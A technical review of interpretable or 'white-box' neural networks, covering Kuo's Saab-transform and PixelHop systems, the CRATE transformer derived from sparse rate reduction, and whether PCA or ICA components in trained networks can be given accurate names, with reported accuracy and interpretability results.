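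The convolutional layers use a variant of PCA called the Saab transform, short for "subspace approximation with adjusted bias". For a patch of N numbers, the first filter has the value 1/√N everywhere, so its response is proportional to the patch's average. Kuo and colleagues call this the DC filter, after direct current in electronics. They then subtract the average from every patch and run PCA on what remains. The leading components become the other filters, called AC filters after alternating current.

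A filter's response can be negative, and the ReLU that follows would then replace it with zero. The Saab transform avoids this by adding the same constant b to every response. If a is a filter of length one, the response a · x can never be more negative than minus the length of x. It is therefore enough to choose

b ≥ max ‖x‖,

where the maximum is over all the patches.

For example, a 2 by 2 pixel patch might have the value 1 in the left column and 3 in the right. The DC filter is ½ everywhere, so its response is 4. An AC filter with ½ on the left and −½ on the right gives −2, which ReLU would turn into 0. If no patch has a norm above 5, we can add a bias b of 5, which makes the two responses 9 and 3. The mirror image of the patch, with 3 on the left and 1 on the right, gives 9 and 7. ReLU changes none of these values, so it preserves the direction of the edge. The bias doesn't affect the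 next layer's PCA, because that layer first subtracts the average of its patches.

With this bias, ReLU no longer gives the axes the special status it gives them in an ordinary convolutional layer. The max pooling after each convolutional layer gives them that status instead, because it keeps the largest of four neighbouring values in each channel, and rotating the channels first would change the result.

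For MNIST, the first layer has six filters of 5 by 5 pixels. The second has 16 filters, each covering 5 by 5 positions in all six channels, or 150 numbers. Pooling reduces the second layer's output to 16 maps of 5 by 5 values. Kuo and colleagues drop the DC map, so the final layers receive 375 values.

Labels enter only at this point. The images of each digit are divided among 12 clusters of similar images, which gives 120 groups, and each training image i gets a target tᵢ with a 1 for its group and 0 for the other 119. The weights A and constants w of the first final layer then minimise

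Σᵢ ‖A xᵢ + w − tᵢ‖²,

an ordinary least-squares regression that needs no repeated adjustment. The same method sets the weights of the next layer, with 84 outputs, and of the last, with one output per digit. Clustering allows for variety within a class: regressing directly from the 375 values to the ten digits did not work very well.

### Accuracy and adversarial attacks

Kuo and colleagues compared the feedforward network with LeNet-5 trained by backpropagation. They also built a hybrid that kept the PCA filters but trained the final layers by backpropagation. For CIFAR-10, all the networks had more filters to handle colour. Chen and Kuo measured two of the three networks again a year later in a follow-up paper, *PixelHop* (2019). The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

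| Network | MNIST, 2018 | MNIST, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2018 | CIFAR-10, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 97.2 | 97.5 | 62 | 62.1 |
| Hybrid | 98.4 | – | 64 | – |
| Backpropagation | 99.9 | 99.0 | 68 | 68.7 |

The 99.9% accuracy given for LeNet-5 is hard to believe, because in 2014 Chan and colleagues gave 0.23% as the lowest error known on MNIST, and that result relied on artificially distorted extra training images. By the 2019 figures, the feedforward design lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and 6.6 on CIFAR-10.

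On CIFAR-10, training the hybrid's final layers by backpropagation recovered two of the six points lost, and the other four were probably lost because of the filters. Kuo and colleagues measured how well single dimensions separate the classes. After the second convolutional layer, the feedforward network's dimensions separated them less well than the ordinary network's. They attribute this to the feedforward network's convolutional layers not using labels. Principal components preserve whatever varies most in the data, which may not be what distinguishes the classes.

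The robustness tests used three adversarial attacks. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in the direction that raises the network's error, and the basic iterative method takes several smaller steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and it distorted the images least. An attacker needs a network's weights to compute these changes, so the table shows the network each attack targeted. The other figures are accuracy in per cent.

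| Attack | Aimed at | Ordinary, MNIST | Feedforward, MNIST | Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | Feedforward, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Ordinary | 6 | 56 | 15 | 21 |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 1 | 46 | 12 | 31 |
| DeepFool | Ordinary | 2 | 96 | 15 | 59 |
| Fast gradient sign | Feedforward | 34 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| Basic iterative | Feedforward | 57 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| DeepFool | Feedforward | 97 | 2 | 68 | 16 |

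The last three rows show that the feedforward network fails just as badly when the attacker targets it, although it looks robust in the first three. Knowing how to derive the weights gave no protection, and Kuo and colleagues rate both designs as low in robustness.

The success of the attacks depends heavily on the final layers. Kuo and colleagues built three feedforward networks with identical convolutional layers but different clusters in the final ones. DeepFool reduced the targeted network's accuracy on MNIST to 2%, but the other two stayed between 78% and 81%. Kuo and colleagues suggest combining several such networks by vote, since more of them take little computation to build, but they did not test voting or an attack on all the networks at once.

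### From PixelHop to green learning

Kuo's group then abandoned the neural network structure but kept the Saab transform. PixelHop, the system in Chen and Kuo's follow-up, has four units in a row. Each unit combines the values at a pixel with those of its eight neighbours and reduces the result with the Saab transform. Max pooling between units makes the neighbourhoods larger. A regression on clusters, five per class, reduces each unit's output to 50 features. A support vector machine then classifies a new image by comparing its 200 features with those of stored training images.

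PixelHop scored 98.9% on MNIST and 71.4% on CIFAR-10. A version that pools the values in three ways before the regression scored 99.1% and 72.7%, beating LeNet-5 slightly on MNIST and by four points on CIFAR-10, though PCANet had scored higher on CIFAR-10 five years earlier. The advantage over LeNet-5 was clearer with little data. Given 1/128 of the training images of Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, PixelHop beat LeNet-5 by 13.4 points. Chen and Kuo also expected PCA to filter out small adversarial changes, but they did not test this, and the attacks on the feedforward network give reason to doubt it.

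*PixelHop++* (2020) changed each stage to process the previous stage's channels separately instead of mixing them all. This is possible because PCA leaves those channels nearly uncorrelated. With K channels and patches of S by S positions, it reduces the number of weights in a complete transform from S⁴K² to S⁴K. The channels form a tree in which each later channel is computed from a single channel in the previous stage.

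*Green Learning* (Kuo and Madni, 2022) presents these systems as an energy-saving alternative to deep learning and explains why later versions dropped the bias. The bias was meant to stop the next layer from confusing a pattern with its negative, such as a light stripe with a dark one. Kuo and Madni argue that this confusion arises only when backpropagation adjusts successive layers together. Without the bias, responses can be negative, and one later system takes their absolute values before pooling. A unit in that system responds equally to a light stripe and a dark one, so an accurate name has to cover both.

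The main attraction of these systems is their small size. DefakeHop++, which detects faked videos of faces, has 238,000 parameters. On one collection of fakes, it scored an AUC of 0.967 after training on videos from that collection and 0.624 after training on a different one. The best large network trained on the different collection scored 0.674 with 19.5 million parameters.

More recent work applies the transform to other tasks. *GUSL-Dehaze* (2025) uses it to remove haze from photographs, and *GreenPhase* (2026) uses it to detect when seismic waves arrive in earthquake recordings. *GreenPhase* applies filters of different lengths to capture slow and fast patterns, and adds a hand-designed feature that measures how unevenly energy is distributed around the arrival time. The meaning of this feature was set in advance, whereas a person would have to work out what each Saab feature means after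 it is computed.

A system in this line of work can be called "transparent" even if much of it is an ordinary neural network. *Efficient Human-Object-Interaction (EHOI) Detection via Interaction Label Coding and Conditional Decision* (2024) follows the principles of green learning, which it describes as transparent in its processing. But the first stage of its system is DETR, an object detector built on ResNet50, and both were trained with backpropagation. The second stage takes DETR's detections as input, so it can be no easier to interpret than they are.

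### A transparent derivation and a meaningful dimension

Kuo and colleagues call their feedforward network mathematically transparent, and Chen and Kuo call PixelHop a white box. Both descriptions are fair when applied to how the weights are derived, because someone with the data can recompute a weight and state the problem it solves. For example, a weight might be 0.3 because that is the seventh entry of the second eigenvector of the patches' covariance matrix. Ordinary training reaches each weight through many small adjustments, so no single weight can be explained this way.

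A dimension is meaningful if a person can name the feature its activation measures and the name proves accurate when tested. PCA makes clear how each dimension is derived, but doesn't guarantee that the dimension is meaningful. The same is true of CRATE, a transformer whose structure is derived from a mathematical objective.

A transparent derivation is useful even without names. A name found in one run of ordinary training may not fit the next, but PCA filters are much more stable. Chen and Kuo computed PixelHop's filters from increasingly large sets of CIFAR-10 images and compared a sample of these filters with those computed from all 50,000 images. The filters of the first two units settled with about 1,000 images, and those of the last two with about 2,500. A good name for one of these filters should therefore still fit after a rebuild on similar data, unless the sign flips or two components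 have nearly equal variance. The final layers of the feedforward network are less stable because they depend on how the clustering starts.

At the first layer, a filter's derivation sometimes also gives its meaning. On a patch of 5 by 5 grey pixels, the DC filter's response is five times the average brightness, so "brightness" is a complete and exact name. Kuo and colleagues describe the AC filters, which are small pictures, as dominant stroke patterns. This name is less exact, because PCA requires each filter to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. A later filter therefore describes what the earlier ones leave over, and need not match a stroke that anyone writes. A real stroke will usually produce responses in several filters.

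The second layer of the feedforward network is harder to describe. Each filter is still derived exactly, as an eigenvector of a 150-by-150 covariance matrix, but its weights combine responses from six channels at 25 positions. Max pooling has also replaced each group of four responses with the largest, so the pixels that affect a unit depend on the image. Unlike in PCANet, no single picture is equivalent to the filter.

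Kuo and colleagues contrast the feedforward design with AlexNet, a larger image classifier trained by backpropagation. They show a channel in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer whose nine strongest responses are all to images containing cat faces, though nine images don't prove that it responds only to cats. In the feedforward design, they explain, a pattern like this is typically a combination of responses from many filters at right angles to one another. So if the feedforward network represents cat faces, it probably does so along a direction that matches no single dimension, and knowing how every weight was computed does not reveal that direction.

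The first PixelHop unit is the easiest to describe, but its features are the least useful for classification. Using one unit's features at a time, Chen and Kuo correctly classified 52.3% of the CIFAR-10 images with the first unit, 67.9% with the second, 69.1% with the third and 67.9% with the fourth. Calling such a system interpretable because its first filters are readable would therefore mean relying on its least informative part.

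The tree in *PixelHop++* makes a later dimension somewhat easier to describe. Each dimension is computed from a single earlier channel, so a reader could interpret one as, say, "how the response to a vertical edge changes from left to right". But the description gets longer with every stage, and pooling still makes it approximate.

Using class labels to choose dimensions doesn't name them either. Kuo and Madni describe a test that splits the images at a threshold on one dimension and measures how mixed the classes are on each side. Suppose it splits 50 images of a 3 and 50 of a 5 into two groups, each with 45 images of one digit and five of the other. The uncertainty about the digit falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the dimension would rank as useful. But the dimension might respond to the curve at the top of the digit, the slant of the handwriting or something that has no everyday name.

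Dimensions have names by construction again only in the final layers of the feedforward network, because the targets for those layers come from labels. A unit in the first of these layers stands for one cluster of one digit, such as the fourth cluster of 7s, and the average of that cluster shows what kind of 7 it is. Even these names are approximate, because some 7s and 9s look alike. Kuo and colleagues expect such a 7 to also produce a considerable response in the units for 9s.

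## Deriving a transformer from compression into subspaces

PCA describes a whole data set with one set of directions. This works poorly if the data contain several kinds of thing, because crows may vary along a few directions and gulls along a few different ones. One can extend PCA by fitting several low-dimensional subspaces, which are lines, planes or higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin. Shen's digit classifier did this with one subspace per digit, using labels to decide which images belonged to each.

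In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) built a transformer on this idea. Their network, CRATE, comes from Yi Ma's group at the University of California, Berkeley. They defined a measure of how well a set of vectors fits into several subspaces, then derived each layer as one step towards improving that measure. They call the result "white-box" and fully mathematically interpretable.

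### The coding rate

Each vector in a transformer represents a token, which is a fragment of text or a patch of an image. Let the columns of Z be N tokens of d numbers each. Suppose we want to record the tokens so that a reader can reconstruct them with an error of about ε. Tokens that spread over many directions take more bits to record than tokens that lie along a few. The coding rate estimates the average number of bits per token:

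R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(Nε²)) ZZᵀ).

The determinant is a product of eigenvalues, so the rate is a sum over the principal directions of the tokens. If sᵢ is the tokens' mean squared value along direction i, then

R(Z) = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + d sᵢ/ε²).

The formula approximates the exact rate for Gaussian data, and *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function* (2025) derives a network from a different approximation.

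Let the p columns of a matrix U_k be directions of length one, at right angles to each other, that span subspace k. The product U_kᵀZ then gives the tokens' coordinates within that subspace, and the cost of recording them subspace by subspace is Rᶜ(Z) = Σ_k R(U_kᵀZ). The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to

maximise R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the entries of Z that are not zero. The first term spreads the tokens out as a whole, the second compresses them within each subspace, and the third makes them sparse.

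Take two tokens in two dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and the horizontal and vertical axes as the two subspaces.

| Tokens | R | Rᶜ | R − Rᶜ | Non-zero entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 6.66 | 5.67 | 0.99 | 2 |
| (1, 0) twice | 3.83 | 3.33 | 0.50 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) twice | 3.83 | 5.62 | −1.79 | 4 |

The best arrangement puts one token in each subspace. Rotating both the tokens and the subspaces by 45 degrees leaves R and Rᶜ unchanged but raises the number of non-zero entries in the first row from 2 to 4. Only the sparsity term depends on the axes, which is why Yu and colleagues added it.

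### From a compression step to attention

To reduce Rᶜ, one can repeatedly move the tokens a small distance against its gradient. CRATE makes one such move per layer, an approach called unrolled optimisation. With γ = p/(Nε²), the gradient is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σ_k U_k U_kᵀZ (I + γA_k)⁻¹, where A_k = (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ).

Each entry of A_k measures how similar two tokens are within subspace k. Yu and colleagues simplify this expression in three ways. Matrix inverses are expensive, so they replace (I + γA_k)⁻¹ with I − γA_k, the start of its series expansion. They pass the similarities through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that add up to 1, so that each token draws mainly on tokens from its own subspace. They also assume that the subspaces together cover the whole space evenly, so that Σ_k U_kU_kᵀZ is roughly Z. A step of size κ then becomes

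Z ← (1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σ_k U_k (U_kᵀZ) softmax(A_k).

This closely resembles attention, the operation by which a transformer's tokens exchange information. Suppose a subspace has one direction and three tokens have coordinates 2, 1 and 0 along it. The middle token's similarities to the three are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the weighted average of the coordinates is 1.58. An ordinary attention head also computes a weighted average. It uses two learned matrices (query and key) to find the weights and a third (value) to choose what to average, whereas CRATE uses U_kᵀ for all three.

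### From a sparsity step to thresholding

The other two terms of the objective ask for tokens that are sparse but still spread out. The gradient of R(Z) again involves a matrix inverse, so Yu and colleagues take a shortcut. They introduce a matrix D, called a dictionary, whose columns are nearly at right angles, and look for a sparse Z such that DZ is close to Y, the output of the attention step. Since D is almost a rotation, Z has about the same coding rate as Y. They also replace the count of non-zero entries with the sum of absolute values, which is easier to minimise, and require every entry to be non-negative:

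minimise λ‖Z‖₁ + ‖Y − DZ‖² over Z ≥ 0.

One step of a standard method for this problem, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), gives

Z ← ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ).

By default, η = λ = 0.1, so the threshold ηλ is 0.01. If D is the identity matrix, the step turns the token (0.5, 0.008, −0.3) into (0.49, 0, 0). This layer replaces the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that processes each token separately.

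In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the residual stream without changing the output. In CRATE, the whole token passes through the ReLU, so the stream has a privileged basis. Later versions multiply the sparse values by a dictionary before passing them on, so only the sparse values have one.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is not rigorously justified. They also derived a thresholding layer more rigorously, under simplifying assumptions. With that layer, CRATE correctly classified 68.6% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, compared with 70.8% for the usual version.

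### What training still has to learn

The derivation determines the order of the operations, the use of one shared matrix in each attention head and the position of the ReLU, but not the subspaces U_k or the dictionary D. Backpropagation learns separate U_k and D for each layer, usually by minimising classification error, a loss that doesn't include sparse rate reduction. The designer chooses the number of subspaces, their dimension and the step sizes.

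Earlier work in the same line of research did derive a network's weights. *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* (2020) and *ReduNet* (Chan and Yu, 2021) describe how to construct the network, called ReduNet, layer by layer in a forward pass, much as Kuo's group constructed their convolutional network. ReduNet measured compression within labelled classes instead of learned subspaces, and the matrix inverses in its layers made it hard to scale. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that starts from PCA, interprets both convolutional networks and transformers as unrolled optimisation.

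CRATE as trained in practice also departs from the derivation. Yu and colleagues replaced the matrices U_k on the output side of the attention step with a freely learned matrix W, which raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.3% to 70.8%. They mainly report results for this modified network.

### Whether the layers compress

The attention step can do the opposite of what its derivation promises, as Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) found in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*. The implementation adds the attention result to Z but omits the factor (1 − κγ), which would have shrunk Z. To see why this matters, write Rᶜ as a sum of terms ½ log μ, where each μ is an eigenvalue of I + γA_k and is at least 1. The derivation relies on the approximation

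log μ ≈ (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)².

At μ = 1.5, the slope of the right-hand side is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a downhill step lowers μ. Omitting the factor is equivalent to dropping the first term, which leaves a slope of −0.5, so a downhill step raises μ. Hu and colleagues checked this by applying 12 attention steps with random weights and no thresholding, and the coding rate within the subspaces rose at every step.

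They then trained four versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attention step | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| As derived, without the shrinking factor | 76.9 | 43.4 |
| Sign reversed, so that it compresses | 81.5 | 55.1 |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5 | 60.6 |
| Output matrix learned freely (standard CRATE) | 86.7 | 62.4 |

Making the step compress helped, but two changes with no basis in the objective helped more.

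Measurements on complete networks are mixed. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues found that compression and sparsity improved from layer to layer in most cases, and more clearly after training. Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective on the CIFAR datasets. The objective improved through the first nine of 12 layers in untrained networks, perhaps because the ReLU compresses the tokens, but training made it worse at almost every layer. The two studies used different images, and only the second included the overall spread R(Z), so both results may be right.

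The objective does seem to track generalization. Trained variants of CRATE that scored better on it tended to have a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.45, the highest of the measures Hu and colleagues compared. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.1 points.

### Accuracy and larger versions

The original CRATE, with 22.8 million parameters, reached 70.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer (ViT) with 22.1 million. More than tripling CRATE's size raised its accuracy only to 71.3%.

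Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, traced this limit to the thresholding layer. They gave the dictionary more columns than the tokens have dimensions, which added 5.3 points in their setup. Using a second dictionary to turn the sparse values back into a token added another 2.0. They also added a connection that carries the token around the layer. Their large model reached 85.1% after training on a bigger image collection. With the second dictionary, the layer follows the derivation less closely, because the sparse values are chosen to reconstruct the token with one matrix but the network decodes them with another.

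More recent work removes parts instead of adding them. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) reduces the sparsity layer to a plain ReLU and trains the network on the spreading term R(Z) with a self-supervised method, which needs no labels. The resulting network has about 31% fewer parameters than CRATE. It scored 88.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.2% for CRATE, and matched CRATE on CIFAR-100.

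### Objects in the attention maps

An attention head gives each image patch a weight, and these weights form a map of which patches the head uses most. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023) found that CRATE's maps often outline the main object, although they had trained it only to classify images. They compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two cover. The average was 23.9% for a small CRATE and 14.1% for a small ViT with the same training. At the next size up, the figures were 23.6% and 19.2%. A ViT trained with DINO, a more elaborate self-supervised method, scored about 27%.

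The researchers took these scores from the best-performing head in each model. The scores support the claim that some head separates objects from backgrounds, and the example maps suggest that different heads pick out different parts of an animal. But each head works with a subspace of many dimensions, so even a head that reliably found legs would not be enough to name any single dimension. The longer CRATE paper, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), describes this kind of analysis as post-hoc interpretability.

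### Neurons in a CRATE language model

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested individual units. They trained CRATE language models with one to 12 layers, and matching models with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same text. They examined the sparse values in CRATE's thresholding layer and the hidden neurons in GPT-2's MLP.

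For each unit, one language model read passages with the unit's activations and wrote an explanation. Another predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Of the three metrics, "top-and-random" used a mix of the most activating 64-token passages and random ones, "random-only" used only random 64-token passages, and the third used eight-token excerpts from across the range of activations. The table gives average correlations, multiplied by 100, with CRATE first and GPT-2 second.

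| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-and-random | Random-only | Short excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

CRATE scored higher at every size except the one-layer model, though at 12 layers the two designs were almost level on two of the three metrics. The improvement of "up to 103%" in the paper's abstract is the random-only result for six layers, where the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.06. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half a per cent of the variance in a unit's activation, so the explanations predict very little in either design.

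CRATE's advantage also depends on which model predicts the activations. With two layers and the top-and-random metric, CRATE led by 3.4 points with a 7-billion-parameter model, but by less than 0.2 points with a 70-billion-parameter model. With six layers, the lead was nearly the same with both.

Bai and Ma considered whether CRATE's units are easier to explain only because the model is smaller or worse at predicting text. The 12-layer CRATE outscored a six-layer GPT-2 of equal size on all three metrics, and a half-trained CRATE scored lower than the finished one, which counts against both explanations. CRATE does predict text less well than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss was 3.46, compared with 3.11 for GPT-2, so it gave the correct next token about 30% less probability on average (geometric mean).

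One of the better units, with a score of 0.44, responded to passages from biology papers about gene "expression" and "overexpression". The written explanation correctly mentioned mRNA expression but added carbohydrate metabolism and cancer. Bai and Ma also activated some units by hand, and in the examples they show, the predicted words changed in line with the explanation. Activating units this way needs no sparse autoencoder, so it avoids the error that an autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs the activations.

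They also trained sparse autoencoders on the smaller CRATE models. On the short excerpts, the average score rose from about 11 for CRATE's own units to 17 for the autoencoders' features, although it fell slightly on the top-and-random metric. If each CRATE unit stood for a single concept, an autoencoder should have raised the score very little. CRATE's units were also active more often than GPT-2's hidden neurons, despite the sparsity term in CRATE's objective.

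### Why the objective cannot name an axis

Sparse rate reduction favours some sets of axes over others, but it doesn't distinguish the axes within a set. If we swap coordinates 12 and 13 of every token, and the matching rows of each U_k, all three terms of the objective keep their values. A feature could therefore end up in either coordinate, depending on the training run.

Inside an attention head, even the set of axes is arbitrary. For any p-by-p orthogonal matrix Q, replacing U_k with U_kQ leaves both the similarities and the output of the derived step unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity. The 13 components for each digit in Shen's classifier are arbitrary in the same way. A name such as "legs" could fit the whole subspace, but the objective gives no reason to name any of its p coordinates.

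The sparse values in the thresholding layer are better candidates for named dimensions, since they have special axes and the later layers use them. Their meanings still depend on what the network learns through backpropagation, and Bai and Ma had to look for them after training. Reserving coordinate 12 for "black wing" in advance would require labels or another term in the training objective that distinguishes the coordinates.

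## Checking whether principal components can be named

Sparse rate reduction leaves a layer's coordinates interchangeable, but PCA usually determines specific directions. One can run PCA on the activations of any trained network, then rotate the layer so that each axis is a principal component. This would produce named dimensions with little extra work if people could name principal components more easily than other directions. The mathematics of PCA gives several reasons to doubt that they can.

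### Variance depends on scale

In the bird classifier, wing and beak had the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the leading component was (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two. Suppose we multiply the weights that produce h₁ by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10. The formula for the crow score becomes 0.2h₁ − h₂, and every output stays the same. But the covariance matrix becomes [[200, 10], [10, 2]], and the leading component changes to about (0.999, 0.05), which is almost purely "black wing". Dividing each unit by its standard deviation before finding the components would restore the equal mixture, but it would also give every unit the same variance, whether or not later layers use that unit.

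Training also gives some features more variance than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. One question was easy, because a weighted sum could answer it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance, and the answer to the hard one explained about 5%. Plots of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy question and no obvious pattern for the hard one.

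In similar experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the hard feature was whether the sum of some inputs was odd. It appeared along the third component when the network also learned one easy feature, and along the sixth when it also learned four easy features. Someone who named only the first two components would therefore have missed the hard feature, which was half of what the simplest of these networks computed. This happens partly because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features.

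In a language model, one component can explain nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the first component explained 93% of the variance in layer 3 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, but less than 5% in copies with untrained weights. Training evidently created this direction, but it does not necessarily represent an important concept. At the end of the model, normalising the activation vectors reduced the first component's share from 64% to 6%, so much of the variance there probably came from a few unusually long vectors.

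### Right angles and equal variances

Principal components must be at right angles to each other, but features need not be. Suppose a layer stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees away, and the two vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The first component, with eigenvalue 1.5, lies halfway between the two features, and the second, with eigenvalue 0.5, is at right angles to the first. Neither matches a feature, and no other pair of perpendicular axes could match both.

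PCA also can't return more components than the layer has dimensions. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) points out that PCA therefore can't separate features in superposition, where there are more features than dimensions.

PCA has no unique answer when eigenvalues are equal. For example, if wing and beak are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix C is the identity, so C v = v for every direction v. The wing axis, the beak axis and the diagonal between them each explain 50% of the variance, and any rotation of the axes is equally valid.

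Software will still return a particular pair of axes, because a finite sample never has exactly equal variances. If the measured covariance is 0.01 instead of zero, the leading component is (1, 1)/√2. If it is −0.01, the leading component is (1, −1)/√2, which is 90 degrees away. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same error would turn the axes by only about half a degree.

### Independent component analysis

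Independent component analysis, or ICA, can often choose between axes that have equal variance. Like concept whitening, it first whitens the data and then rotates the axes, but it needs no example pictures. It looks for the rotation that makes the distributions of the coordinates as unlike a bell curve as possible, because a mixture of independent features usually looks more like a bell curve than any one of them does.

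For example, let two independent features each be zero in 90% of photographs, 3.16 in 5% and −3.16 in the other 5%. Each has a variance of 1, so PCA cannot choose any axes. But the kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve, depends on the angle θ between a direction and the first feature:

kurtosis = 3 + 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

Kurtosis is 10 along either feature and only 6.5 along the diagonal, so ICA recovers the two features, but not their order or signs. Its axes no longer have to be at right angles once it maps them back to the original activation space.

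If both features followed bell curves, the components would have a kurtosis of 3 under every rotation, so ICA could not choose a rotation either. ICA also assumes that the features are independent, so it may misrepresent concepts that often occur together, such as airplanes and sky. Like PCA, it returns at most one component per dimension.

*A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning* (2016) compares principal component analysis with independent component analysis on artificial images with one rectangle on each side. Each independent component described only one side of the image, while the principal components did not show how the images had been made. On photographs of faces, each principal component seemed to mix the person's identity, the style of glasses and the lighting.

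### A filter bank with known features

A fair test of a naming method needs a layer whose features are known in advance. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built one from 28 Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and resemble filters in the early layers of trained image networks. Each is a wave that fades towards the edges:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²)/(2σ²)) cos(2πx′/λ + ψ),

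where x′ and y′ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by the filter's angle. The filters covered 7 by 7 pixels and differed in three ways: their frequency 1/λ, their angle, and their phase ψ, which determines where the light and dark stripes fall.

Dey and colleagues collected the filters' activations, fitted PCA and ICA to them, and chose 32 evenly spaced points along each component, from its lowest observed value to its highest. For each point, they generated an image that would produce roughly the activations at that point. They then judged which feature was changing across each component's row of images.

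With either three or six components, PCA revealed frequency and phase but not angle, while ICA revealed all three features. Two other methods revealed none of them.

They repeated the test on the first two layers of InceptionV1 with 16 components each. Earlier researchers had sorted the neurons in these layers by hand, which suggested seven features to look for. ICA again revealed all seven. The table shows the results for PCA.

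| Feature | Filter bank | InceptionV1, first layer | InceptionV1, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | missed | found |
| Angle | missed | found | found |
| Phase | found | found | found |
| Green/purple contrast | – | found | found |
| Orange/blue contrast | – | found | found |
| Green/red contrast | – | missed | missed |
| Blue/red contrast | – | found | found |

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed the angle in the filter bank because its components must be perpendicular to each other. That may be right, but PCA did find the angle in both layers of InceptionV1, so the constraint doesn't always prevent PCA from finding it.

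ICA did better in the experiment, but the result is weak evidence that either method produces nameable axes. The researchers judged the images themselves and knew which features to expect, which they warn invites confirmation bias. They also counted how many expected features appeared somewhere among the 16 components, rather than how many components had a clear name. In later layers they had no clear list of features to look for, and interpreting each component took about two minutes.

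Results from language models also favour ICA over PCA. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) fitted ICA to three models, including GPT-2, after dividing each activation vector by its length to limit the influence of extreme values. ICA consistently did better than PCA in sparse probing, which tests how well a few components can identify a concept. Expert annotators also examined 150 randomly chosen independent components and named 127 with high confidence. They did not examine principal components, so this result can't show which method's components are easier to name.

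According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), PCA did worse than most other methods, including sparse autoencoders, at detecting concepts and at steering a model's output, but it did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model stores information.

### Principal components and single neurons

Dey and colleagues later viewed PCA more favourably after comparing it with single neurons instead of ICA. The 2025 version of their work, *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, examines AlexNet. As before, they made a row of pictures for points along each direction, but this time they included neurons as well as principal components, and 22 other people judged the results.

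Participants saw each row twice, once in the correct order and once shuffled, and had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they were more accurate for principal components than for neurons in every layer. The difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers, which come near the end of the network.

This is better evidence than the researchers' own reading of the pictures, because the task has a correct answer. But participants didn't have to name anything. A participant can see that a row changes smoothly from dark forests to bright beaches without knowing whether the component measures brightness, sand or the presence of trees. A component that mixes all three would also pass the test.

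The other main argument concerns completeness, or how fully an explanation reflects what the network does. In the first fully connected layer, 42 principal components explained 80% of the variance, while explaining the same share took the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. PCA always does at least as well as individual neurons in this comparison, because no other 42 perpendicular directions can explain more variance than the first 42 components. The result shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated, but not that the components are meaningful.

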